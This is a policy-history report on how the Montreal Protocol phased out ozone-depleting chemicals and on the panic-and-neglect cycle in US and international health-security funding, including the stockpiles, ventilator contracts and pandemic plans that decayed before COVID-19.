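In March 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials still expected substitutes for key uses, mainly refrigeration, to take at least five years. If development really took about that long, a programme continued at full strength from 1981 might have had substitutes ready by about 1986, before the treaty existed. This is only a rough guess, because the later effort had more money and more companies behind it. From 1980 to 1985, the main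 producers made nearly 4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types.

*DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD teaching case, asks why DuPont did not act as early as the 1970s. The company had little to act on in the first half of that decade. Its delay after 1980 is harder to excuse, because by then it had candidate substitutes and most atmospheric chemists accepted the theory that CFCs deplete ozone.

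### From Vienna to Montreal, 1985 to 1987

International talks had begun in 1982 but soon stalled because each side wanted the other to make the sacrifice. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in aerosols, which most of them had already done. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had, and its factories were running so far below the cap that their output could have kept growing for years. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits, and its members promised only to cooperate on research and keep negotiating.

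Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this *ozone hole*. The hole made the danger visible, but scientists disagreed about its cause until late 1987, and the negotiators in Montreal agreed not to base the treaty on it.

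Pressure also came from the United States, where an environmental group had sued EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 proposal. The settlement obliged the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate. American producers now faced possible limits at home that would not apply to their foreign competitors. In September 1986 their industry group endorsed a global limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont went along with it. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

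### How the treaty works

The Protocol sets each limit as a percentage of a country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) in a baseline year, which for CFCs was 1986. Countries had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998.

The limits applied to the five main CFCs as a group, with each tonne weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1) and 500 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113 (weight 0.8) had a baseline of 1,400. To reach 700, it could stop using the solvent and cut CFC-11 by only 300 tonnes. Governments could therefore start with whichever use proved easiest to replace, without having to know in 1987 which one that would be.

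The treaty requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, environmental effects and available technology. If a review shows that faster cuts are possible, members can make an *adjustment* to the schedule for any substance the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a qualified majority. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new substance takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments saved a great deal of time, since ratifying an amendment can take a country years.

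Countries outside the treaty might have taken over the production that members gave up. To prevent this, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's start in January 1989. Later restrictions covered exports and products such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose most of its foreign market and, eventually, its suppliers.

Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year had ten extra years to meet each limit. India and China still refused to join because they would have had to pay for new technology to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the added cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if the two countries joined, which they did by 1992. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers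 the treaty, announced that members had agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

Finally, members could ask for an *essential-use exemption* after the phase-out date if a use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Without the exemption, a few medical products with no replacement could have delayed the phase-out of everything else. Countries had to apply for a limited quantity and an expert panel examined each request, so the exemption shrank as new inhalers reached the market.

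### From a half cut to a full phase-out

The original schedule was too weak to stop CFC-12 from accumulating. In March 1988, DuPont told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over populated northern latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The treaty's first technology review, in 1989, found that countries could cut CFC use by at least 95% by 2000. In London in 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

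| Meeting | CFC cuts required of richer countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

From 1994 to 1999, the original Montreal schedule would have allowed a country to use a total of 4.35 times the amount it used in 1986. The London revision reduced this total to 2.25 times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen revision reduced it to 0.5 times, before exemptions. Poorer countries had until 2010 to end their use.

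Some substitutes also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) break down sooner than CFCs but still contain chlorine, so members accepted them only as a temporary replacement. Developed countries then had to cut HCFCs by 35% by 2004, 65% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, according to EPA's timeline. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed to reduce them too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

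### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics often say that the Montreal Protocol offers few lessons because the problem was easy. It did help that a handful of companies made nearly all the CFCs, that substitutes existed, and that the producers could expect to sell these at a higher price. A government can negotiate with 19 companies much more easily than with millions of farmers or drivers, and the CFC market was worth only $2.7 billion a year in 1988.

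But most of these conditions also held in 1981, when DuPont cut its research and EPA dropped its proposal. The same companies dominated the market, and DuPont had already published its list of promising compounds. Turning a compound that works in a laboratory into a product requires finding a cheap way to make it, testing whether it is poisonous, building a factory, and redesigning compressors and lubricants to suit it. That work had hardly begun when governments signed the treaty.

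Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, gives the fullest account of what changed in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Before 1987, governments relied largely on CFC producers to tell them whether substitutes were feasible, and the producers had little reason to be optimistic. The treaty's technology panels brought in engineers from companies that used CFCs, such as electronics manufacturers. These companies needed alternatives because the first cuts were already law, and on the panels they could learn what others had tried. The panels' reports showed that faster cuts were possible, which led governments to tighten the limits. Tighter limits then enlarged the market for substitutes and gave companies more reason to develop them.

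Electronics firms had regarded CFC-113 as indispensable for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years they were using water, solvents made from citrus peel, or soldering methods that left nothing to clean off. Few of these alternatives came from the CFC producers, so a count of the substitutes those producers had ready in 1987 would have badly underestimated what was possible. The producers also moved quickly. They shared the cost of toxicity tests from late 1987, and six months after the signing the Los Angeles Times reported that DuPont was competing intensely with foreign companies, including Japanese ones. By the early 1990s, factories were making HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and cars.

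Parson's account doesn't explain everything. DuPont resumed its research in 1986, before the treaty, so the expectation of regulation must have been enough to restart the work. The evidence also showed worse damage at each step, and governments might have tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992 for that reason alone. The two influences are hard to separate. Still, the panels could tell governments whether hospitals and food shops would be able to keep their refrigerators running, which governments could not learn from the atmospheric evidence alone.

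### What the treaty prevented

No unprotected region exists for comparison, so Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer …?*, simulated an unprotected world. Their model linked atmospheric chemistry to temperature and winds, so ozone loss could change the circulation, which in turn affected the remaining ozone. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year without regulation, and ran the model to 2065, when production would be about ten times that of 1987.

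In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Holes open over both poles and last all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics becomes cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and the ozone there falls to almost zero within about five years. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

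Actual losses have been far smaller. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* cites measurements showing that ozone outside the polar regions in 2017 to 2020 was 2% below its 1964 to 1980 average.

The difference between 17% and 2% reflects more than the Montreal Protocol, because Newman and colleagues compared regulation with no regulation at all, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols nine years before the treaty. It is also hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer disappeared. Measured against a more realistic alternative, such as a weaker treaty or one signed ten years later, the damage avoided would be smaller. The 3% growth rate is also an assumption, although a modest one by the standards of the mid-1980s. The 2065 figures show how dangerous the gases were, and the timing of the tropical collapse shows that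 much of the harm would have come suddenly, after many years in which the tropics seemed safe.

Recovery is slow because the gases last so long in the atmosphere. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment is appearing in stages, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the main report for release at the end of the year.

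A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. According to WMO (2026), the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was among the five weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss more than 25% below the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles during its peak season, and NOAA estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

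### Illegal CFC-11 and the remaining gaps

By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all CFC production worldwide. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Old insulating foam leaks CFC-11, but the team thought such leaks were unlikely to have increased so abruptly. They concluded that someone was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

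The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers that summer, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and easy to get. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites and set up more testing. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their pre-2012 level.

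Enforcement worked within about a year of the discovery, but the discovery took about six years and depended on luck, because the stations in Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of the source. Much of the world has no station close enough to locate a similar leak, and researchers never traced the rest of the increase to a particular region.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as *feedstock*, the raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6%. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the same study. About 19 times as much gas therefore escapes as would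 have if use had stayed at its 2000 level with a 0.5% loss. Reimann and colleagues calculate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

The members have the procedures to close the exemption, but they have been slower to pay for the monitoring that would reveal the next violation. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed that regions such as the Global South need more measuring stations, but could not settle the arrangements for the countries that would host them. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade, and will return to the question in 2027.

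## How health-security money rises after an outbreak and falls again

Public money for epidemics usually runs out unless a legislature renews it, whereas a limit in the Montreal Protocol stays in force until the members change it. Governments vote large sums during an outbreak and much less once it has passed. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, calls this "cycles of panic and neglect" (quoted in Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus*, 2020). The *panic-and-neglect cycle* wastes warning time because health departments could be using the quiet years between outbreaks to train staff and build laboratories. In American budgets since 2001, the cycle is clear in the grants to states and hospitals, but not in every kind of health-security spending.

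### How emergency money runs out

The US Congress funds federal health agencies in two ways. *Regular appropriations* cover one fiscal year, which begins in October of the previous calendar year, and most programmes get a similar sum each year. *Emergency supplemental appropriations* are one-off sums for a particular crisis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, passes much of both to state and local health departments.

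Suppose a state receives $10 million of emergency money during an outbreak. It spends $4 million on laboratory equipment and $6 million on 30 extra staff, who cost $3 million a year. After two years it still has the equipment, but it needs another source of money to keep the staff. If its regular grant hasn't grown, it lets them go. When the next warning comes, it needs extra time to recruit and train people before it can use the equipment.

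The response to H5N1, a strain of bird flu, shows how regular budgets can fail to take over from emergency funding. H5N1 killed six people in Asia in 1997 and had reached Europe by late 2005, and health officials feared that it would change enough to cause a human pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the Bush administration asked Congress in November 2005 for $7.1 billion over three years, nearly all of it for the health department. Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June, but it never provided the third-year instalment of about $1.2 billion.

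In spring 2007 Congress put $625 million for pandemic flu into an emergency bill, which President Bush vetoed in a dispute over the Iraq war. Legislators dropped the money from the next version. The administration had objected to counting flu preparedness as emergency spending because its regular budget request for fiscal 2008 already included $1.2 billion for it. Congress then approved about $870 million of that request, in a bill that Bush also vetoed. By late November 2007, two months into the fiscal year, the request was still unmet. Each side had a reason to leave the cost to a different bill, though nobody had argued that the danger was over.

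The health department's appropriations for pandemic flu fell from almost $5.7 billion in fiscal 2006 to $100 million in fiscal 2007. Actual spending fell more gradually, because agencies could use the emergency money over several years. CDC gave the states the last $24 million of one instalment in 2008, according to its *PHEP Timeline*.

### State and hospital grants before COVID-19

Two regular programmes pay for most local preparation. One supports state and local health departments, and the other helps hospitals plan for a surge of patients. Both began as responses to terrorism. Sharfstein and Lurie date modern American preparedness from the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, a $2.9 billion bioterrorism law set aside $1.1 billion in January 2002 for preparedness, disease surveillance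 and hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and began offering round-the-clock service. So the grants were already near their peak when SARS, a deadly coronavirus disease, spread from China in 2003.

The table compares the one-off sums with the regular programmes. The emergency figures for H1N1 and Ebola come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) and cover only CDC's share, so the full packages were larger. The state figures up to 2009 come from CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. The 2017 figure is calculated from the later increases listed in *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020). The hospital figures come from *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness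 funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020).

| Outbreak | One-off emergency money | Regular state programme | Regular hospital programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | no large package | $1,039 million (2003) | $498 million (2003) |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005–06 | $5.6 billion (health department) | $823 million (2006) | between $498 million and $362 million |
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | $2.0 billion (CDC only) | $747 million (2009) | $362 million (2009) |
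| Ebola, 2014 | $1.8 billion (CDC only) | about $659 million (2017) | $227 million (2018) |

In 2019 the state programme received $675 million, 35% less than in 2003. Consumer prices rose by about 39% over those years, so the programme's purchasing power fell by about 53%. The 2003 figure includes a one-off supplement for smallpox. Compared with 2002, funding was 28% lower in cash and about 49% lower after inflation. The older figures also cover a few extra activities, so the safest summary is that purchasing power fell by about half.

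Funding for the hospital programme fell further, by 54% in cash terms between 2003 and 2018, or two-thirds after inflation, according to Sen-Crowe and colleagues. Farberman and colleagues use a different series, in which funding fell from $515 million in 2004 to $275.5 million in 2020, or about 61% after inflation. They wrote for Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for larger public health budgets, but CDC's own table shows the same decline in the state programme up to 2009.

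The emergency money did not make up for these cuts. Between fiscal 2005 and 2007, while Congress approved $5.6 billion to fight bird flu, the state programme shrank from $919 million to $767 million. The administration had requested most of the emergency money for expanding vaccine manufacturing, which is useful in a pandemic but does not pay for the staff who trace the first cases in a state.

An outbreak can even take money away from preparedness. When the Zika virus reached the Americas, states lost $44 million of their preparedness grants while CDC waited for Congress to act. Congress eventually gave CDC $394 million for Zika, but Farberman and colleagues point out that a health department can't easily rehire people it has lost. State health agencies had 98,877 full-time-equivalent staff in 2016, which fell to 91,540 in 2019.

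### Money that should end and programmes that lasted

Some emergency spending is meant to be temporary. A government that buys vaccine for one outbreak has no reason to buy the same amount every year, and a factory only has to be built once. A fall in total spending after an outbreak is therefore weak evidence of neglect. A fall in funding for the regular programmes that pay for staff is better evidence, because those costs continue between outbreaks.

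The decline was uneven even among the regular programmes. CDC's spending on the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies, almost doubled from $298 million in fiscal 2003 to $570 million in fiscal 2009, while the state programme lost more than a quarter of its funding. One possible reason is that legislators can more easily see the use of stored antibiotics than of an epidemiologist's work in a year without an epidemic.

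Sen-Crowe and colleagues also report that CDC's whole preparedness budget fell from $1,522 million in 2010 to $850 million in 2020, a drop of 44% before adjusting for inflation. Much of that drop came from moving the stockpile to another part of the health department in fiscal 2019. Without the stockpile, CDC's preparedness budget was about $944 million in 2009, so the fall to 2020 was about 10% on the same basis.

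Congress sometimes turned temporary money into regular money. In fiscal 2020 it replaced expiring funds for health security abroad with an annual sum, and it continued a programme of Ebola training and treatment in hospitals. In 2018 it had created a standing fund, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, so that the government could respond to an outbreak without first waiting for a new law. Officials drew $105 million from the fund within days of declaring an emergency over the new coronavirus in early 2020.

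The reserve fund has survived too. It held $541 million in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But regular budgets have contributed only $275 million since it began, compared with $600 million from two emergency laws in March 2020. An older fund for public health emergencies still exists, but with a balance of only $56,508. Programmes created after a crisis often last, but they usually lose the money they need to maintain their original capacity.

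### Attempts to finance preparedness internationally

Coronavirus research had a similar problem. SARS had disappeared by the end of 2004, and most of the demand for a vaccine disappeared with it. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had made a SARS vaccine by 2016 but couldn't find the money to test it in people. The vaccine might not have worked against COVID-19, but human trials would have shown earlier whether the approach was safe.

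After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, governments and foundations set up several bodies to maintain funding between outbreaks. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines that companies find unprofitable, started in 2017 with about $460 million from three governments and two foundations. CEPI could fund a trial when there was no outbreak, which directly addressed Hotez's problem.

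In 2017 the World Bank tried insurance, selling $320 million of bonds whose buyers earned high interest but would lose some of their capital if an epidemic met certain conditions. Related contracts raised the total cover to $425 million. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people but triggered no payment, because too few died in a second country. COVID-19 did trigger the bonds, and the Bank released about $196 million to 64 poor countries in April 2020, more than two months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency. WHO had asked for $675 million for its first response plan alone. The bonds also did little to help countries prepare, since they paid out only once an epidemic was already large.

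Brookings describes a study of what donors as a whole spent on *global functions*, such as vaccine research and epidemic control, which benefit many countries at once. These functions received 23% of donors' health funding in 2013, 29% in 2015 and 24% in 2017. In constant dollars, spending rose from $5.9 billion to $7.3 billion, then fell only slightly to $7.0 billion. The share fell after 2015 mainly because donors spent more on individual countries, but the study also found that they had not sustained the extra pandemic funding that had driven the rise.

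*Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) traced international payments for health security from 2016 to 2022 and found that the distribution of preparedness money had changed "remarkably little". About 70% went to Africa throughout, and most types of work kept a steady share. These findings are compatible with the cycle, because shares can stay steady while the total rises and falls, and the data exclude what governments spend at home. The study does show that COVID-19 did not change donors' priorities. Immunisation took a much larger share in 2022, but the researchers saw no increased investment in training health workers. They also could not tell how much of the emergency money had paid for anything lasting, because donors report too little about what it bought.

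Malaria provides a longer and clearer record. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the disease came back 75 times in 61 countries after control programmes had reduced it. Brookings attributes most of these resurgences to policymakers who withdrew funding once malaria seemed to be under control.

In 2022 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund, which gives poorer countries grants to prepare before an epidemic starts. Its first round paid out $337 million, while countries had asked for more than $2.5 billion. In December 2023 it announced a second round of about $500 million. One of the Brookings writers had estimated before COVID-19 that preparedness needed an extra $3.4 billion every year. The fund is better designed than the bonds, but it has been much too small to fill that gap.

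WHO's members also negotiated a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. The United States had left the talks that January, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO. The members left the hardest question for a separate annex, which would set out how countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen get access to the resulting vaccines. The agreement could not open for signature until they had settled the annex. The ozone negotiators had also started with a weak treaty, but their first limits took effect within two years of being signed.

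### American budgets after COVID-19

COVID-19 produced the largest surge so far. By September 2024 CDC had awarded $59.6 billion in COVID-19 grants to state, tribal and local agencies, about 90 times what the regular state preparedness programme paid out that year. CDC's regular budget also grew, by 9% in fiscal 2022 and 11% in fiscal 2023, and has since stayed at about $9.2 billion.

Little of this money reached the two preparedness programmes. The state grants came to $654 million in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), compared with $623 million in 2020. Prices rose by about 21% over those four years, which included the pandemic, so the grants lost roughly 13% of their real value. Hospital grants were $240 million, barely more than the 2018 figure given by Sen-Crowe and colleagues.

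The emergency money then ended abruptly. *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025) reports that the health department cancelled more than $12 billion of grants from the COVID-19 period in 2025. The department reasoned that the pandemic was over, but the grants were also paying for modern data systems, laboratory capacity and faster case reporting, which are useful in any outbreak. Katherine Wells, the director of public health in Lubbock, Texas, said six months' notice would have given her time to find ways to keep some of the work going. Courts halted the cancellations for the states and cities that sued, while the lawsuits continued.

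The administration also proposed to cut CDC's budget by 53% in fiscal 2026, and emergency preparedness funding by 52%. Congress rejected most of these cuts. CDC's preparedness budget fell by less than 3%, from $938 million to $913 million, and the agency's total budget hardly changed. Yet between the end of fiscal 2024 and May 2026, CDC lost about 3,600 employees, or 28% of its workforce, as Trust for America's Health reports in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The loss came during a year with the worst flu season in nearly a decade and the most measles cases since 1991, according to Trust for America's Health's *Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies at Risk*.

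For fiscal 2027 the administration has again asked for large cuts, though their size depends on how one counts programmes that would move to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at 18% on the administration's basis of comparison, but warns that this doesn't fully account for programmes that would shrink or close after moving. Trust for America's Health tries to include them and estimates a cut of 31%, or $2.86 billion.

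Nobody knows how much protection this spending has bought. The health department has defined 15 abilities that a prepared public health system should have, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. GAO found that the department neither requires states to have these abilities nor collects information on which states do, though the department agreed to start collecting it. Without that information, Congress cannot tell a state that has lost half its trained staff from one that has kept them all, provided both submit their plans on time.

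The next large grant to expire was designed by Congress to repair the effects of earlier funding cycles. CDC expects to award $5 billion over five years to 107 health departments so that they can hire and keep staff and modernise their data. Most of the money comes from a one-off 2021 law. The regular budget for public health infrastructure was $360 million in fiscal 2026, a little over a third of the grant's average of $1 billion a year. When the grant ends on 30 November 2027, the departments may have no money to pay the people they hired with it.

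## How stockpiles and plans had decayed before COVID-19

In the 2000s, governments spent much of their emergency money on masks, ventilators, mobile hospitals and plans for using them, all of which were meant to last. By January 2020, when COVID-19 began to spread outside China, the United States and Britain had much less protection than one would expect from their past purchases and exercises.

A hospital can run short of masks in a pandemic because nobody bought a reserve or because the reserve ran down. The reserve may also hold medicines for a different disease, or the masks may still be in a warehouse when patients arrive. Each failure needs its own remedy. Buying more masks, for example, doesn't help a hospital that gets them a month late.

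### The American mask reserve

In 2006, the US government used emergency money for pandemic flu to buy the Strategic National Stockpile 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues report in *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* that officials sent out 75% of these, or about 78 million, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* puts the number at 85 million. Either way, the reserve was there when hospitals needed it, so the purchase was a productive use of the warning time.

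Between 19 and 26 million N95 masks should have remained in the US stockpile. In mid-2009 the manufacturers' trade group urged the government to restock at once, and a CDC-funded report repeated the advice in 2010. But by late February 2020 the stockpile was down to 12 million, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

ProPublica traces the failure to the budget disputes of the early 2010s. In 2011 the Obama administration asked Congress for $655 million for the stockpile. Congress approved $534 million, 10% less than the year before, and the administration next requested only $486 million. If funding had stayed at its 2010 level until Obama left office, the stockpile would have received $321 million more.

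Officials gave priority in their limited budget to drugs that no one else would buy, such as treatments for anthrax, because hospitals could normally get masks from ordinary suppliers. This makes sense for an attack on one city, when the rest of the country can send supplies, but in a pandemic every hospital orders at once. That happened in 2009, when mask manufacturers faced a backlog of two to three years. The stockpile's director was one of Patel's co-authors in 2017, and its managers understood the problem.

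Even if the government had replaced every mask, the stockpile would still have been too small. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe flu pandemic. The original 104 million would have covered 3 to 6% of that, and the 12 million left in 2020 covered less than 1%. Poor maintenance therefore explains only a small part of the shortage. The government had never bought as many masks as its own experts thought necessary, nor arranged for factories to increase production quickly.

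*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that the stockpile's staff shipped about 90% of its pandemic supplies between 11 and 24 March 2020. The shipments included about 12 million N95 respirators and followed a distribution plan written for influenza.

### California's mobile hospitals

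California made its own preparations for pandemic flu. In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million. The state planned to have them working within 72 hours of a call, according to California Healthline's *California Looks to Mobile Hospitals for Emergencies*. It also bought 50 million N95s, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, the news site CalMatters later reported.

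California used some of these supplies in 2009. By late November the state had given 7.3 million N95s to 27 counties and decided to distribute up to half of its reserve, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009). The mobile hospitals stayed in storage because no disaster had been large enough to require them.

In 2011, while trying to close a budget deficit, California cut the $1.7 million a year that paid for fresh supplies and for crews to set up its emergency hospitals. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be almost useless in a disaster, because technicians would need time to test and recalibrate the equipment and replace old medicines. In 2012, California Healthline reported that officials were considering whether to get rid of the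 hospitals.

Maintaining the hospitals from mid-2011 to January 2020 would have cost about $15 million, nearly as much as buying them. Legislators could reasonably have decided that 600 beds were not worth that price. But the hospitals were useful only if maintained, and the state paid for about five years of maintenance.

The federal government made a similar mistake with its ventilators. In spring 2020 President Trump told states that 10,000 were in reserve. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) found that another 2,109, more than one in six of the government's total, were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed in late summer 2019 and a dispute had delayed the new contractor.

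### The cheap ventilator that arrived too late

Government planners had known for years that they needed more ventilators and that existing models were too expensive and complicated to stockpile in large numbers. In September 2010 the health department gave Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, a three-year contract worth $6.7 million to design a cheap portable model. Infection Control Today's *BARDA Funds Development of Next-Generation Portable Ventilators* explains that the machines had to be easy to use, because experienced staff would be scarce in a severe pandemic.

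In 2012 Covidien, a much larger manufacturer, bought Newport for $108 million. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Medtronic responds to NY Times story about failed ventilator contract* (Whooley, 2020), Covidien asked the government for more money and moved Newport's executives to other work. Covidien then asked to leave the contract, and by 2014 the government had cancelled it without receiving any ventilators.

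Medtronic, which later bought Covidien, blames the original design. It says that Newport had promised more than it could deliver, that the machine would have cost far more than the agreed price, and that it lacked the required approval for use on newborns. Medtronic has an obvious interest in this version, but the takeover may well have ended a project that was already in trouble. Either way, the government had relied on one small company and had no backup.

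The US government started again in September 2014 with the Dutch company Philips, which received $13.8 million to develop a ventilator. The contract gave the government an option to buy 10,000 ventilators at $3,280 each, or $32.8 million in total. Philips fell behind, and officials repeatedly moved the deadlines. The dates below come from *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy.

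| Date of agreement | Design due | Last of the 10,000 ventilators due |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | September 2017 | June 2019 |
| August 2016 | February 2018 | November 2019 |
| April 2019 | September 2019 | June 2021 |
| March 2020 | already finished | September 2022 |

The country might not have had all 10,000 ventilators in time even if the Trump administration had held Philips to the 2016 schedule, though the staff report argues that it would have. The government could buy the machines only after regulators had cleared the design, and a stricter official could not have made an unfinished design work. Firmer management might have exposed the delays sooner or led the government to pay a second company to develop an alternative.

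The report's evidence about early 2020 is stronger because it comes from emails. On 21 January, the day CDC announced the first American case, Philips wrote to the health department and offered to speed up delivery. Six weeks later, on 4 March, the department first asked about the offer. Philips suggested changing the contract, and officials agreed before asking how much time this would save. Philips replied that it could not promise to save any. The department still signed the change, which removed every deadline before September 2022.

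In April the government ordered 43,000 of another Philips model at $15,000 each, although the staff report describes the two models as functionally identical. Philips had delivered 12,300 of the 43,000 when the government ended the contract early, according to ProPublica.

### Preparing for the wrong disease

Some defences were in good condition in 2020 but had been built mainly for threats other than a coronavirus. The American stockpile began as a defence against chemical and biological attack, and most of its purchases still served that purpose. A GAO audit, as reported by the security news site HSToday, found that the health department committed nearly $5 billion of its regular funds to the stockpile between fiscal 2015 and 2021, mostly to counter anthrax and smallpox.

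When officials did plan for a pandemic, they nearly always planned for influenza. They expected to recognise flu patients by their symptoms, so they made no plans for large-scale testing. But people can spread COVID-19 before they feel ill, or without ever feeling ill, and only a test could identify them. The Inspector General found that the stockpile was severely short of testing supplies because officials had planned for influenza.

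The committee that advised the stockpile on purchases might have corrected this, but it did not meet between 2018 and 2020 because its parent office was reorganising. Managers were still using a 2016 review of their inventory. In August 2019 federal and state officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They found that the country depended on foreign factories for protective equipment and that other governments would probably keep their own supplies. The office sent out its report on the exercise in January 2020, too late for anyone to act on it.

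Influenza was a sensible priority because it had caused most of the previous century's pandemics, but preparing for little else was a mistake. The World Health Organization's lists of urgent research priorities for 2017 and 2018 included the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and the 2018 list added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection.

### Britain's plans and exercises

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (2024), that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought it was among the best prepared in the world.

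Britain had one confirmed case of SARS in 2003, and the patient survived. Officials still ran an exercise called Shipshape that June. It showed the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency, then England's public health body, recorded that other countries had controlled SARS by tracing and isolating people, without a vaccine or a rapid test. It also warned that Britain had too few staff to do this in a long outbreak.

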